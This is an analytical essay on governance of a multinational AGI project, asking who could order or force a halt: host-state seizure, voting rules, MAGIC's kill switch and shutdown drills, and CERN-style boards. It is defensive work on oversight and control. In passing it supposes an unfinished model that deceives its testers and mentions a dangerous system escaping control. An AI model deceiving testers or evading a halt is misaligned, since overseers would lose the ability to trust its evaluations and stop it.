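# Who could halt a multinational AGI project

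## What it means to halt a shared AGI project, and why a host state might seize it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work people can do. The developers closest to it are competing private companies. A multinational AGI project would replace some or all of that competition with a joint effort that several governments own, fund or oversee. It would need large data centres for frontier training runs, the computations that produce models at or beyond the most capable level so far. The host is the state whose territory those data centres stand on. It would have votes and contracts like its partners, but it would also have police and soldiers near the data centres.

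One proposal, MAGIC, would be a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Another, an "Intelsat for AGI", would give states votes in proportion to their shares, as the international satellite organisation Intelsat once did. The Intelsat plan comes from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

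The case for a shared project usually starts with the race between AI companies. A company that expects a rival to release first has a motive to shorten its safety work, and so does its rival. If states pool their chips, money and researchers and forbid frontier training elsewhere, that pressure should ease, at least among the members.

Pooling might also give the project a longer lead over everyone outside it, and so more time to pause. Forethought argues that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Companies have little such time today. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei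 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A joint project with a strong outside rival would have similarly little time to pause.

Sharing control of the finished system could also reduce the risk of autocracy. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and rosehadshar, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately simple calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any given democratic leader has authoritarian designs. With one leader in charge, the risk that someone tries to turn the project into an autocracy is 20%. If four leaders would all have to collude, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' inclinations are independent, which seems doubtful because the politics of allied democracies often move together. It also assumes that each government can stop the others. If the host can run the data centres without its partners, only its own leader's intentions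 matter, and the risk is back at 20%.

A multinational project also has drawbacks. Forethought expects it to be more bureaucratic than a project run by the US alone, which could make it fall behind or mishandle safety, and thinks secrets would be harder to keep among more parties. Compared with regulated private companies, a single project concentrates power and may innovate less. Forethought favours a multinational project only tentatively.

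No such project existed at the start of December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory is to work on frontier models, but its funding is small for that purpose. Forethought, extrapolating from current trends, expects the largest single training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Other recent initiatives have different aims. In October the US and 16 other countries endorsed one on AI for scientific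 discovery and researchers' access to computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, which would monitor developers rather than build AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

### Ordering a halt, causing one and making it last

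Halting a project means stopping a training run or all development work, temporarily or permanently. A clause that lets a board "pause development" may not specify who could enforce the pause or who could end it.

Authority is the recognised right to order a halt. A treaty, charter or vote confers it, and a council can hold it without owning any chips. Physical ability is the power to cause a halt, with or without that right, by cutting the electricity, disabling the chips or locking out the engineers. The host's government will nearly always have this ability on its own soil, but a partner will usually have it only if the designers build in a mechanism such as a remote switch. States that supply chips, or the machines for making them, have a weaker form of this ability, because an embargo does little to a training run already under way but can deprive the next one of chips.

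Keeping the work stopped is harder. Engineers save the state of a training run at intervals, so they can resume an interrupted run with little lost. Finished models also remain, along with the chips and the staff's know-how, and anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and enough computers can run it. If a halt leaves all of this in one government's hands, it will probably last only as long as that government wants. Members will also face pressure to resume if rivals keep training, which is one reason to combine a joint project with a ban on frontier training elsewhere. And an order that covers only training lets existing models keep running, so if some of them do AI research, progress will continue during the pause.

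Today each frontier company can halt its own training, but nobody has an established power to halt everyone's. Anthropic, for example, announced in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, and it did not bind competitors. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but that too would be the company's own judgement. The US government has so far left such decisions to the companies. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety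 Accord* that the accord, signed on 29 September by President Trump and six companies' executives, calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should have that freedom. A government could still intervene by passing a law or taking over a company.

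### Why seizure becomes more tempting near AGI

A host state seizes the project if it takes control of the project's computers, staff or models in violation of the agreement. Forethought's example is the US government taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

Before that point, the host has less to gain. It would get buildings, chips and models that competitors could probably match within months, and it would risk losing its partners' money, researchers and supplies. Near AGI, the gains could be much larger. MacAskill and rosehadshar point out that somebody has to decide what the AGI should aim at and whose instructions should prevail. By default the project's governing board would decide, so whoever captures the project would make those decisions. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, the project could gain a "decisive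 strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Their examples include automating over 99% of the economy, building an army very rapidly, disarming other powers without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from developing superintelligence. They consider this speculative but plausible.

The penalties for seizure may weaken over the same period. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to bring the US into a joint project: withholding chips and chip-making equipment, closing their markets to US AI products, and barring their citizens from working on US projects. The same threats could be used to deter a seizure, but most of these measures take months or years to hurt, and chips already in the host's data centres would keep working. The host would also need foreign researchers less once AI could do a researcher's job.

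A rough inequality shows how these changes combine. Let *V* be the value to the host of sole control, *s* the share of that value it would get by staying in the project, and *C* the harm it would suffer from its partners' retaliation. The host gains from seizing the project if (1 − *s*)*V*, the extra value from sole control, is greater than *C*. A host with a 40% share would gain if 60% of *V* were greater than *C*. As AGI approaches, the host's share becomes more valuable, but so does the part that belongs to others, and a falling *C* makes seizure still more attractive. The inequality assumes that the seizure succeeds, which overstates the temptation. It also assumes that control can be divided like money, which probably understates the temptation, since a government that wants to dominate gets little from 40% of the votes.

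All this depends on fast progress. If bottlenecks slow AI's effects on the economy, or if competitors soon catch up, *V* stays modest and the partners have time to respond. MacAskill and rosehadshar consider that outcome possible, and they argue that the danger depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated an intelligence explosion is. But governments would have to agree on safeguards before they knew how it would unfold. Fear of seizure could also do damage by itself, because a partner that expects the host to shut it out has a reason to leave early or to copy the weights while it still can.

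### Where resisting seizure and being able to stop conflict

Designers can protect the project against seizure by ensuring that no state can run it alone. They can scatter the data centres, require several governments to consent to important commands, or divide access to the models. These measures also make it harder to order a halt. If six states each have one data centre and a training run can continue on any four, no single host can seize the project, but two alarmed governments can't end the run by shutting down their own sites unless a third joins them.

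Designers could instead let any member trigger a stop. That would deter seizure quite well, because a host that seized its data centres might find the machines shut down, unless it had disabled the switch beforehand. But a member government might also stop the work to extract money or votes, or a hostile state might hack the switch. If each of ten members had an independent 5% chance per year of causing a stop for a bad reason (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such stop in a year would be about 40%.

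A halt can even benefit the host state if it has secretly copied the weights or is running a national project in parallel, because the halt then holds back everyone except the host. Partners that fear this may be reluctant to vote for a halt even when they think the work is dangerous.

A charter can set different rules for stopping the project and for commanding it, though. It could require broad agreement to train or release a model and much less agreement to stop. This removes part of the conflict, but the risk of bad stops remains.

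### What happens when the members cannot agree

How much agreement a halt requires depends partly on the default, meaning what happens to the training if no motion passes. In a hypothetical project, approval needs two thirds of the votes, the host has 40%, and three other members have 20% each.

If training continues until a vote stops it, the host alone can block a halt, because the three other members together have only 60% of the vote, short of the required two thirds. If training instead stops unless a vote renews it, the host alone can halt the run by withholding its 40%. Any two of the other members can also halt it, because the host and the remaining member together have only 60%.

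| Members that want a halt | Share of votes | Can they halt training that continues by default? | Can they halt training that needs renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member other than the host | 20% | No | No |
| The host alone | 40% | No | Yes |
| Two members other than the host | 40% | No | Yes |
| All three members other than the host | 60% | No | Yes |
| The host and one other member | 60% | No | Yes |
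| The host and two other members | 80% | Yes | Yes |

Under a two-thirds rule, a group needs at least two thirds of the votes to halt training that continues by default, but just over one third to halt training that needs renewal. Under a simple majority, the same groups in this example could halt the run whichever default applied. If training continues by default, a higher threshold protects a run that most members want to stop, even though it may look like a check on the host.

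The host, or any two of the others, could demand concessions at every renewal vote. And if renewal comes up only once a year, a four-month run may be over before anyone votes.

Both defaults only allocate authority. If renewal fails and the host trains anyway, its partners can show that it clearly breached the agreement, whereas under the other rule they would have only a failed motion to halt. In either case, the run continues unless the partners can stop the computers without the host's help.

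## A single laboratory with a monopoly

In the most centralised proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) call for a treaty to set up a single, highly secure facility that would develop advanced AI on behalf of its member states. Everyone else would have to stop developing it. They note that AGI has no agreed definition, so they set the limit by computing power instead. Nobody outside the facility could carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

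Some proposals for governing AI rely on auditing a system after its developer has built it. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, because a system's abilities can improve rapidly during training. They want constant oversight of training and a way to abort it, and part of their case for a monopoly is that this requires putting all such work in one place.

A monopoly could also make a halt easier to sustain. MAGIC would have no lawful rivals, so if the ban on rivals held, it could in principle stop for a year without falling behind.

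### Enforcing the ban on everyone else

Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block training runs above the cap, and would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new domestic monitoring, since cloud providers already track the size of training runs. That is plausible for a start-up that rents its computers, but much less so for Google, which is its own cloud provider, or for a government with its own data centre.

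Controls on chips would have to cover those cases. Members would keep a directory of AI chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment to make them. The restrictions would apply to states that stay out and to members that break the rules, so they would also be a sanction against a host that seizes the laboratory. But they only work on countries that need imported chips, and China is trying to become self-sufficient.

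Frontier models passed the cap long ago. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a companion paper written for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK, describes 10²⁴ FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the cap. Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models, but a rough calculation gives the scale. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Hausenloy and colleagues use as their example, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, like the one the AI company xAI had in 2024, would reach the cap in about seven hours and perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, 300 times the cap. Developers have since built larger clusters with faster chips, so the largest recent runs have probably used several hundred times the cap or more.

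*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a ban without a joint laboratory, nonetheless uses the same limit and prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Adopting the cap now would therefore outlaw the training of new models far weaker than those already on sale, while leaving the existing ones in use unless governments also withdrew them. It would also be hard to police, because thousands of organisations could afford 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $1.4 million on H100s rented at $2 per chip per hour. In 2023, by contrast, Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough computing power for a state-of-the-art model.

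The MAGIC proposal addresses part of this problem by calling for MAGIC to lower the ban's computing threshold as researchers find ways to get more capability out of the same computation. But each reduction brings more organisations under the ban and makes it harder to enforce. If enforcement slips, a halt inside MAGIC mostly helps whoever is training illegally.

### Who decides that the laboratory must stop

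MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4. Its researchers would look for designs that are easier to understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would first try to build a provably safe system that matches existing capabilities, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If they could not prove a system safe, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

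This rule is strict on paper because work stops by default, whereas a run that shows signs of danger continues until someone aborts it. Hausenloy and colleagues want both safeguards but specify no body, vote or officer to operate either. They present the paper as a positive vision and explicitly set aside political feasibility and the rules for enforcing the ban, so it would be unfair to read it as a finished charter. Still, the missing details concern the part of the design that is supposed to justify the monopoly.

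It matters more because nobody can yet meet the standard. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. If MAGIC applied the standard literally, it might never get past its first stage. If it applied the standard loosely, a person or committee would have to accept an incomplete proof, and would in practice hold the power to halt the project.

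The laboratory's director would be a poor choice to halt the project, despite being the obvious one, because a director is likely to want the research to succeed. Miotti and Wasil bring in outsiders by proposing that both MAGIC's researchers and world leaders would need compelling evidence of safety before powerful systems could go ahead. They don't say what happens if the researchers are satisfied and the leaders aren't, or if the leaders disagree with each other.

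Companies would face tighter supervision than MAGIC. Under Miotti and Wasil's scheme, a company working below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to convince a regulator that its system was safe. MAGIC would certify the national regulators and set both the acceptable level of risk and the cap. MAGIC's own work would be the most dangerous, but no comparable outside regulator would examine it.

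Member governments might also know too little to step in. Hausenloy and colleagues want many states to join the ban but few to take part in the most advanced research, and they want the laboratory to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. This caution is reasonable because a technique that makes small models safer might make large ones more powerful. But a state could be bound by the ban and entitled to a share of the benefits without having anyone inside the laboratory who could warn it that a training run looked dangerous.

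### The alarm, the kill switch and the drills

The emergency system in *Taking control* has three parts. Detection would let officials notice a dangerous development quickly, an alarm would warn MAGIC and governments, and a kill switch would stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

Miotti and Wasil mainly describe how such a system would work in a single country, which would build it before any treaty. Developers would register every project above a compute threshold in a government database. A small team of officials would watch for danger using data centre monitoring, audits, whistleblower reports and a direct line to the companies' executives. If the risk passed a preset level, the team would tell the developer or the company supplying the computers to stop.

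The government would rehearse shutdowns every few months. In one suggested drill, officials imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users commit highly dangerous cyberattacks, and they work with OpenAI to take the service offline for a few minutes. Officials would also time how long it takes to halt a training run. These drills are probably the paper's most useful addition, because a power to halt that nobody has exercised may fail for mundane reasons, such as an engineer not recognising the caller's authority. A timed drill would expose such failures while they were still harmless.

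The design doesn't transfer easily to MAGIC, though. In the national version, the "switch" is largely an instruction to a private company, which the state can punish for disobeying. MAGIC would both develop the AI and own the computers, so the instruction would go to the people whose work it would stop. Unless the members could physically cut off the machines, they would depend on the laboratory's cooperation.

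Miotti and Wasil are also unclear about who would give the instruction. In different passages they assign the kill switch to world leaders, to national or international regulators, and to one country's government. These differences hardly matter while a single government is in charge, but they would in a joint laboratory. Suppose the American president orders a run to stop and the Chinese president orders it to continue. If any leader's order to stop is enough, the run ends, and every member in effect has its own kill switch. If the leaders must agree to stop, the run continues. If the charter doesn't say, the staff have to choose whom to obey, and they would probably obey the host government because its police could enforce the order.

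A drill that every government had agreed to beforehand wouldn't reveal this problem. It would measure how fast the machines stop after a valid order, but deciding which orders are valid is harder. The yearly meeting of signatories that Miotti and Wasil propose wouldn't help much in an emergency either.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had recommended something similar, a "symmetric international off-switch" that countries including the US, the UK and China would set up together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still listed as open questions who would run such a switch and when they should use it.

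A draft treaty that would ban superintelligence without creating a joint laboratory offers one possible answer. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, an executive council made up at first of the US and China decides by unanimity. The head of its technical body can change important thresholds in an emergency, but a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. MAGIC could borrow this arrangement by letting one officer stop a run immediately and giving governments a month to decide what to do. The think tank Chatham House similarly says that, in AI crises generally, institutions can activate protocols within their mandates without waiting for states to reach consensus. An emergency officer would deal with the problem of speed, but if the governments were still divided on day 30, training would resume unless the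 charter said that it stayed stopped until they agreed.

### From MAGIC to GUARD

ControlAI, with which Miotti and Wasil were both affiliated, returned to the idea of a joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase plan. In the first phase, Safety, countries would adopt laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for large models. The second phase, Stability, would add international institutions, including a joint laboratory called GUARD.

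The Safety phase is much more specific than the MAGIC paper about who can stop a company. National regulators could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently and, in extreme cases, dissolve the company. Cloud providers would build in ways to shut models down. A commenter on the plan worried that a company might be slow to shut down its own product because of the cost. The commenter suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages over needless shutdowns.

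These powers don't automatically apply to an international laboratory. A treaty organisation has no national licence that a government could revoke, and its members may well give it immunity from the host's courts and agencies, as states commonly do for international organisations. If they instead left GUARD under the host's regulator, the host would be the only member able to halt it unilaterally.

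*A Narrow Path* also relies on regulators that are adequately independent of political decisions. That independence is hard to imagine in China, where the agencies that regulate AI answer to the government and the Communist Party. A Chinese regulator's order to stop a run would in effect come from the Chinese leadership. The order could still be useful, but other members would treat it as a move by a rival state and want their own inspectors to confirm any danger it cited.

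### Whether a neutral site prevents seizure

MAGIC's main protection against being taken over by its host country is the choice of that country. Hausenloy and colleagues want a politically and geographically neutral location. They suggest a country like Singapore, for its technical expertise, technocratic government, stability and good relations with both the US and China. Singapore already brings researchers from rival countries together. Chinese scientists were among the participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But agreeing on a research agenda is a far smaller undertaking than guarding the world's only AGI laboratory.

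Hosting the project in a small neutral state also poses practical problems. Singapore is short of land and electricity, and it stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019. The largest AI sites now draw around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. A small neutral state could host the researchers much more easily than the computers, but whichever state hosts the computers could physically seize them.

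Before AGI, a small host would gain little by seizing the laboratory. It would need foreign researchers to run it and foreign chips to expand it, and if its economy depends on trade, it would be very exposed to sanctions. Closer to AGI, these restraints weaken, as they would for any host, and a small population matters less if AI can build up an economy or an army. A neutral site therefore gives the most protection when seizure is least tempting. Other states could still blockade or invade a small host more easily than the US, and that may deter it more than anything in the treaty.

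The same weakness exposes the host to coercion. A great power could threaten the host's trade or security until it let that power's officials into the laboratory, or could send troops. A neutral site is still harder to seize. If the laboratory were in Nevada, the US government could take it over with a court order and some federal agents. To take it from Singapore, the US would have to coerce or attack another country, which would be harder to pass off as a domestic matter and which China would have strong reasons to resist. This protection comes more from the rivalry between the great powers than from Singapore's own strength, and it would be much weaker if one of them could act before the other noticed.

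Hausenloy and colleagues also propose strict security inside the site. The laboratory's sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and could not do similar work elsewhere after leaving.

These measures should make it harder for spies or hackers to steal the model weights, or for a dangerous system to escape. They do little against a government that sends soldiers, and some of them make a halt harder. Members can't send a stop command over the internet to computers that aren't connected to it. They would need a separate line to the power supply or the chips, or representatives on site, and the host could cut the line or expel the representatives. Miotti and Wasil also count on whistleblowers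 to detect danger, but under the secrecy rules, a scientist who sees only one compartment of the work and faces prison for disclosure would struggle to raise the alarm. A charter could fix this by giving scientists a protected channel to member governments.

Keeping the project at a single site also means that one attack could stop it. The treaty that MIRI summarises acknowledges a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, if other methods fail. If a host seized MAGIC, such an attack would be a very crude way for the other members to force a halt, but the prospect of it might deter a host from seizing the project. However, an enemy could also attack the site to stop a project that was working well, and destroying the building would achieve little if someone had already taken the weights elsewhere.

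As an alternative, Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They accept that this would make security and control harder. One host could no longer seize everything, but if every laboratory kept a full copy of the best model, seizing any one of them might be enough. A halt would also require every laboratory to obey the order.

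The organisation itself might also become a danger. A laboratory with the world's only advanced AI, on the territory of a weak host, could become more powerful than some of the governments supposed to control it. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a later proposal, would also concentrate frontier computing in a few secure facilities. It would let states as well as the central organisation halt dangerous work, partly to prevent that organisation from gaining tyrannical power. MAGIC gives states no such power, beyond whatever control its members write into the treaty.

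### Whether the laboratory should be exempt from the cap

Some people who support a cap on training oppose exempting MAGIC from it. They argue that the cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that an AI that escapes control is as dangerous when an international body built it as when a company did. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, they say, states will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, MAGIC shouldn't exceed it either. They also argue that governments might accept a limit that binds everyone but will resent being told that a more responsible group is exempt.

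Neither of the 2023 papers answers this directly, though both contain material for a reply. MAGIC would use its exemption to start near existing capabilities, try different designs and expand only after proving safety, rather than to build the largest model it could. It would also have no competitor hurrying it. Having fewer developers would also mean fewer risky runs. If ten developers each made one run with an independent 2% chance of catastrophe (an invented figure), the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%, compared with 2% for a single run by MAGIC.

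That reply has some force against the first half of the dilemma, because a cap can be set at a level where one carefully watched run is acceptable and dozens of hurried ones are not. It is weaker against the second half. A monopolist that makes ten such runs in sequence faces the same 18% risk, unless it learns enough from each run to make the next one safer or to stop. The exemption is therefore only as safe as MAGIC's procedure for halting itself, which Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify.

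Miotti and Wasil's own draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), doesn't mention a consortium exempt from the cap. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory, and would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. On a plain reading, that prohibition also covers the laboratory. This seems better than a blanket exemption, because the laboratory couldn't waive the prohibition by accepting its own proof of safety. Someone would still have to judge when a planned system crosses from very high to extreme risk. For key political decisions of this kind, the proposal suggests a council advised by a scientific commission.

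## Member-state councils and expert boards in plans for a CERN for AI

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a favourite model for people who want states to develop AI together. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Each member state has one vote on its council, however much it pays. The council sets the research programme and the budget. It also appoints a director-general by a two-thirds majority, usually for five years, to run the laboratory.

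CERN's director-general can end an experiment that others want to continue. In November 2000 Luciano Maiani closed LEP, then CERN's main accelerator, although its detectors had picked up possible signs of the Higgs boson and many physicists wanted another year. The dispute was about money and the timetable for LEP's successor, not danger. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so a government would gain little by seizing the accelerators. An AI project could divide work between a council and a director as CERN does, but it would need protections that CERN has never needed.

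People use "CERN for AI" to describe plans with very different aims. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label. Some people use it for MAGIC, the monopoly laboratory. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, recounts that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the comparison when she proposed a European AI Research Council to help Europe lead in AI innovation. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, likens today's AI industry to a world where one person makes each building without enough time or expertise. He wants developers to be able to team up. Others mean an institute that tests companies' models.

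The effect of a halt depends on which of these aims the project has. Halting MAGIC would stop all lawful frontier training, whereas American and Chinese companies would keep training models if a European competitor were halted. A testing institute would have no training to halt.

### The Centre for Future Generations' design

One of the most detailed plans is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It proposes an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and might one day train some of the world's most capable models. The founders would be the states of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion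 for data centres. In the Centre's earlier report, Juijn and colleagues recommended one site for the researchers and one to five others for the computers.

A Member Representative Board, with one political representative per state, would control the institution. The European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties. Each state's voting power would depend partly on its investment. Major decisions would need a supermajority, and the founders would negotiate the threshold. The board would appoint and, if necessary, replace the Executive Director, and would approve "significant" decisions to scale up or release models.

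Petropoulos and colleagues want to keep member states out of everything else. They worry that governments would steer money towards their own industries, and cite the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as bodies that political interference has hampered. The board would receive quarterly reports but have no say in daily operations.

Two boards of independent experts would advise the states. The Scaling and Deployment Board would make recommendations on larger training efforts and model releases. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose. Neither board would answer to the Executive Director, who would lead the four other directors and have the power to appoint, dismiss and overrule them.

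Two documents would set out how these arrangements change as AI improves. The Safety and Security Framework would set capability thresholds and the precautions each one requires. If a model became good enough at synthetic biology, for instance, the institution might have to monitor the model's use more closely and protect its weights better. The Responsible Governance Plan would apply the same approach to the institution itself. The states would agree in advance that certain advances in AI trigger extra checks, security vetting or new oversight bodies, so that they don't have to devise these measures in a crisis.

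### Refusing the next scale-up

If the institution had trained one large model and its researchers wanted to train another with ten times the computation, the member states would have to approve the new run by a supermajority. A minority large enough to deny that supermajority could therefore prevent the run from starting.

The size of that minority depends on what "partly weighted" means. Suppose approval takes two thirds of the votes, with half the votes shared equally among 33 founders and the other half allocated by investment. Three states that each paid 20% of the cost would each have about 11.5% of the votes, and their combined 34.5% would be just enough to block approval. If votes followed investment alone, any two of them could block it with 40%. If every state had an equal vote, as at CERN, blocking it would take 12 states.

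This is a fairly strong check, but Petropoulos and colleagues don't define which decisions count as significant. A director could divide a large training run into stages that each seem routine, or keep training an existing model instead of starting a new one. The states could prevent this by writing a limit on computation or capability into the Safety and Security Framework, which they would have to approve anyway.

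The experts' role is also ambiguous. The Scaling and Deployment Board is supposed to be advisory, yet the states would approve scaling decisions that it "proposed". If only the board can make proposals, it could block a scale-up by not proposing it. But if the director can also go straight to the states, the board can only warn them.

### Stopping a run that has started

Suppose the states approve the larger run, and six weeks later engineers find that the unfinished model is deceiving its testers. Petropoulos and colleagues don't say who could stop the run. The decision falls to the Executive Director by default, because daily operations lie outside the states' remit and the Executive Director can overrule the other directors.

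The one real advantage of this is speed, since a worried director could stop the run the same afternoon without asking 33 governments. But, as at MAGIC, the director might prefer to finish the run, and the checks on the director are slow or weak. A three-month run could begin just after one quarterly report and end before the next. The Director of Security would share responsibility for enforcing the Safety and Security Framework, but the Executive Director could dismiss that person. The Scaling and Deployment Board would be safe from dismissal and could audit compliance, but it couldn't order anyone to stop.

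The states could replace the Executive Director with someone willing to halt the run. A two-thirds rule for major decisions would make it easy to refuse a new run, but if replacing the director also counted as a major decision, a director with the support of just over a third of the votes could stay in office and keep training. The states also couldn't cut off the money quickly if they followed the plan's advice to make long-term commitments like those at CERN, whose members promise at least seven years of funding.

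Either of the two documents could include the missing rule. Petropoulos and colleagues want the Safety and Security Framework to build on the policies of leading AI companies. They cite the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, which provided for pausing training if a model became too capable for the company's security measures. The institution could adopt a similar rule and let the Scaling and Deployment Board decide when it applied. The board's experts would need access to test results during training, and the member states could review their decision within a few weeks. This would give the board more than an advisory role, but only in stopping training, where a mistake usually causes only a delay.

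Alternatively, the Responsible Governance Plan could give the experts this power only once models reached a preset level, such as being able to do most AI research. However, in one passage the plan needs approval from both the states and the Executive Director, while in another the states have final approval. If the director's consent is necessary, the director can veto a limit on their own power.

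The states would at least have a better chance of hearing about a problem than under MAGIC's secrecy rules. Petropoulos and colleagues call for whistleblower protection, public safety assessments and disclosure of what models can do while they are still in training. A programme could be closed if its staff hid information without a clear security reason. But closed in-house teams would do the most sensitive work, so outsiders would probably know least about the most dangerous runs.

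### Expelling a member that keeps the machines

Petropoulos and colleagues are unusually frank about misconduct by members. They cite Russia's veto at the United Nations as an example of what happens when an institution can't discipline a powerful member. Their proposed penalties range from suspending a state's votes, through restricting its access to sensitive technology, to expulsion for serious breaches such as sharing technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the institution's mission.

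These penalties would work on a member that needs something from the institution. A host that has taken over a data centre doesn't need a vote on how to use it, and it already has access to whatever models are inside. Expelling it would end its membership but leave it with the machines. The Centre's plan might strengthen a host's position, because it suggests that host countries could pay for their own infrastructure. A government that had paid for the building and the chips could present a seizure as taking back its own property.

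The obstruction clause could also be used against members that want to halt. A state that repeatedly voted against larger runs, or cut the power to a data centre because it feared the model running there, might be charged with obstructing the mission. A charter could prevent this by stating that a vote to stop, or a good-faith emergency shutdown, is never grounds for a penalty.

European law would offer some protection against a host state. Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. If an EU member state seized the project's computers, the Commission could take that state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can order interim measures and impose fines but has no police to enforce them. In May 2021 the court ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border. Poland kept the mine open,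 even after the court imposed a fine of €500,000 a day, and settled with the Czech government the following February. A fine of that size would hardly deter a state that thought it was about to control AGI. If the computers were in the UK, Switzerland or Canada, the court would have even less influence over the host.

Seizure is still less likely here than in a project led by a superpower. EU states depend heavily on one another's markets, and there is little to gain from seizing a laboratory that lags behind American companies. Both protections would weaken if the institution reached the frontier. Its own research could then help, since the plan's suggested hardware projects include tamper-resistant features that help verify how chips are used. But the plan doesn't require the institution to install such features in its own data centres.

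### A blueprint for states other than the US and China

Later in 2025, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed a wider partnership in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It addresses "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money and computing power to stay at the frontier alone. By the group's figures, the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. They argue that without such a partnership, other states will have to choose between depending on foreign AI, which its owners could restrict or cut off, and using less AI and falling behind.

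The proposed partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it has member states, so that enough researchers work in the same place. It would make decisions quickly, with member states overseeing appointed leaders who have wide freedom to act. It might rent computers abroad at first, but it should use as few computers as possible that are foreign-owned or located in non-member states.

The governance outline contains no rule for halting. This is a less serious omission than it would be in a full charter, because the outline is a short memo and Abecassis and colleagues say they don't want to pre-empt the founders' choices. Still, the features they describe affect who could stop a run. Having few sites makes a shutdown simpler to carry out, but it gives the handful of host governments much more physical control than the other members have. Quick decision-making helps in an emergency if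 someone has clear authority to stop the run. Otherwise, it mainly helps the leadership to continue.

Abecassis and colleagues reasonably see it as a weakness that a foreign computing provider could cut the partnership off. Owning the machines would similarly fix that weakness while removing a way for an outsider to stop a dangerous run. The US would keep only a chip supplier's slower influence over future runs.

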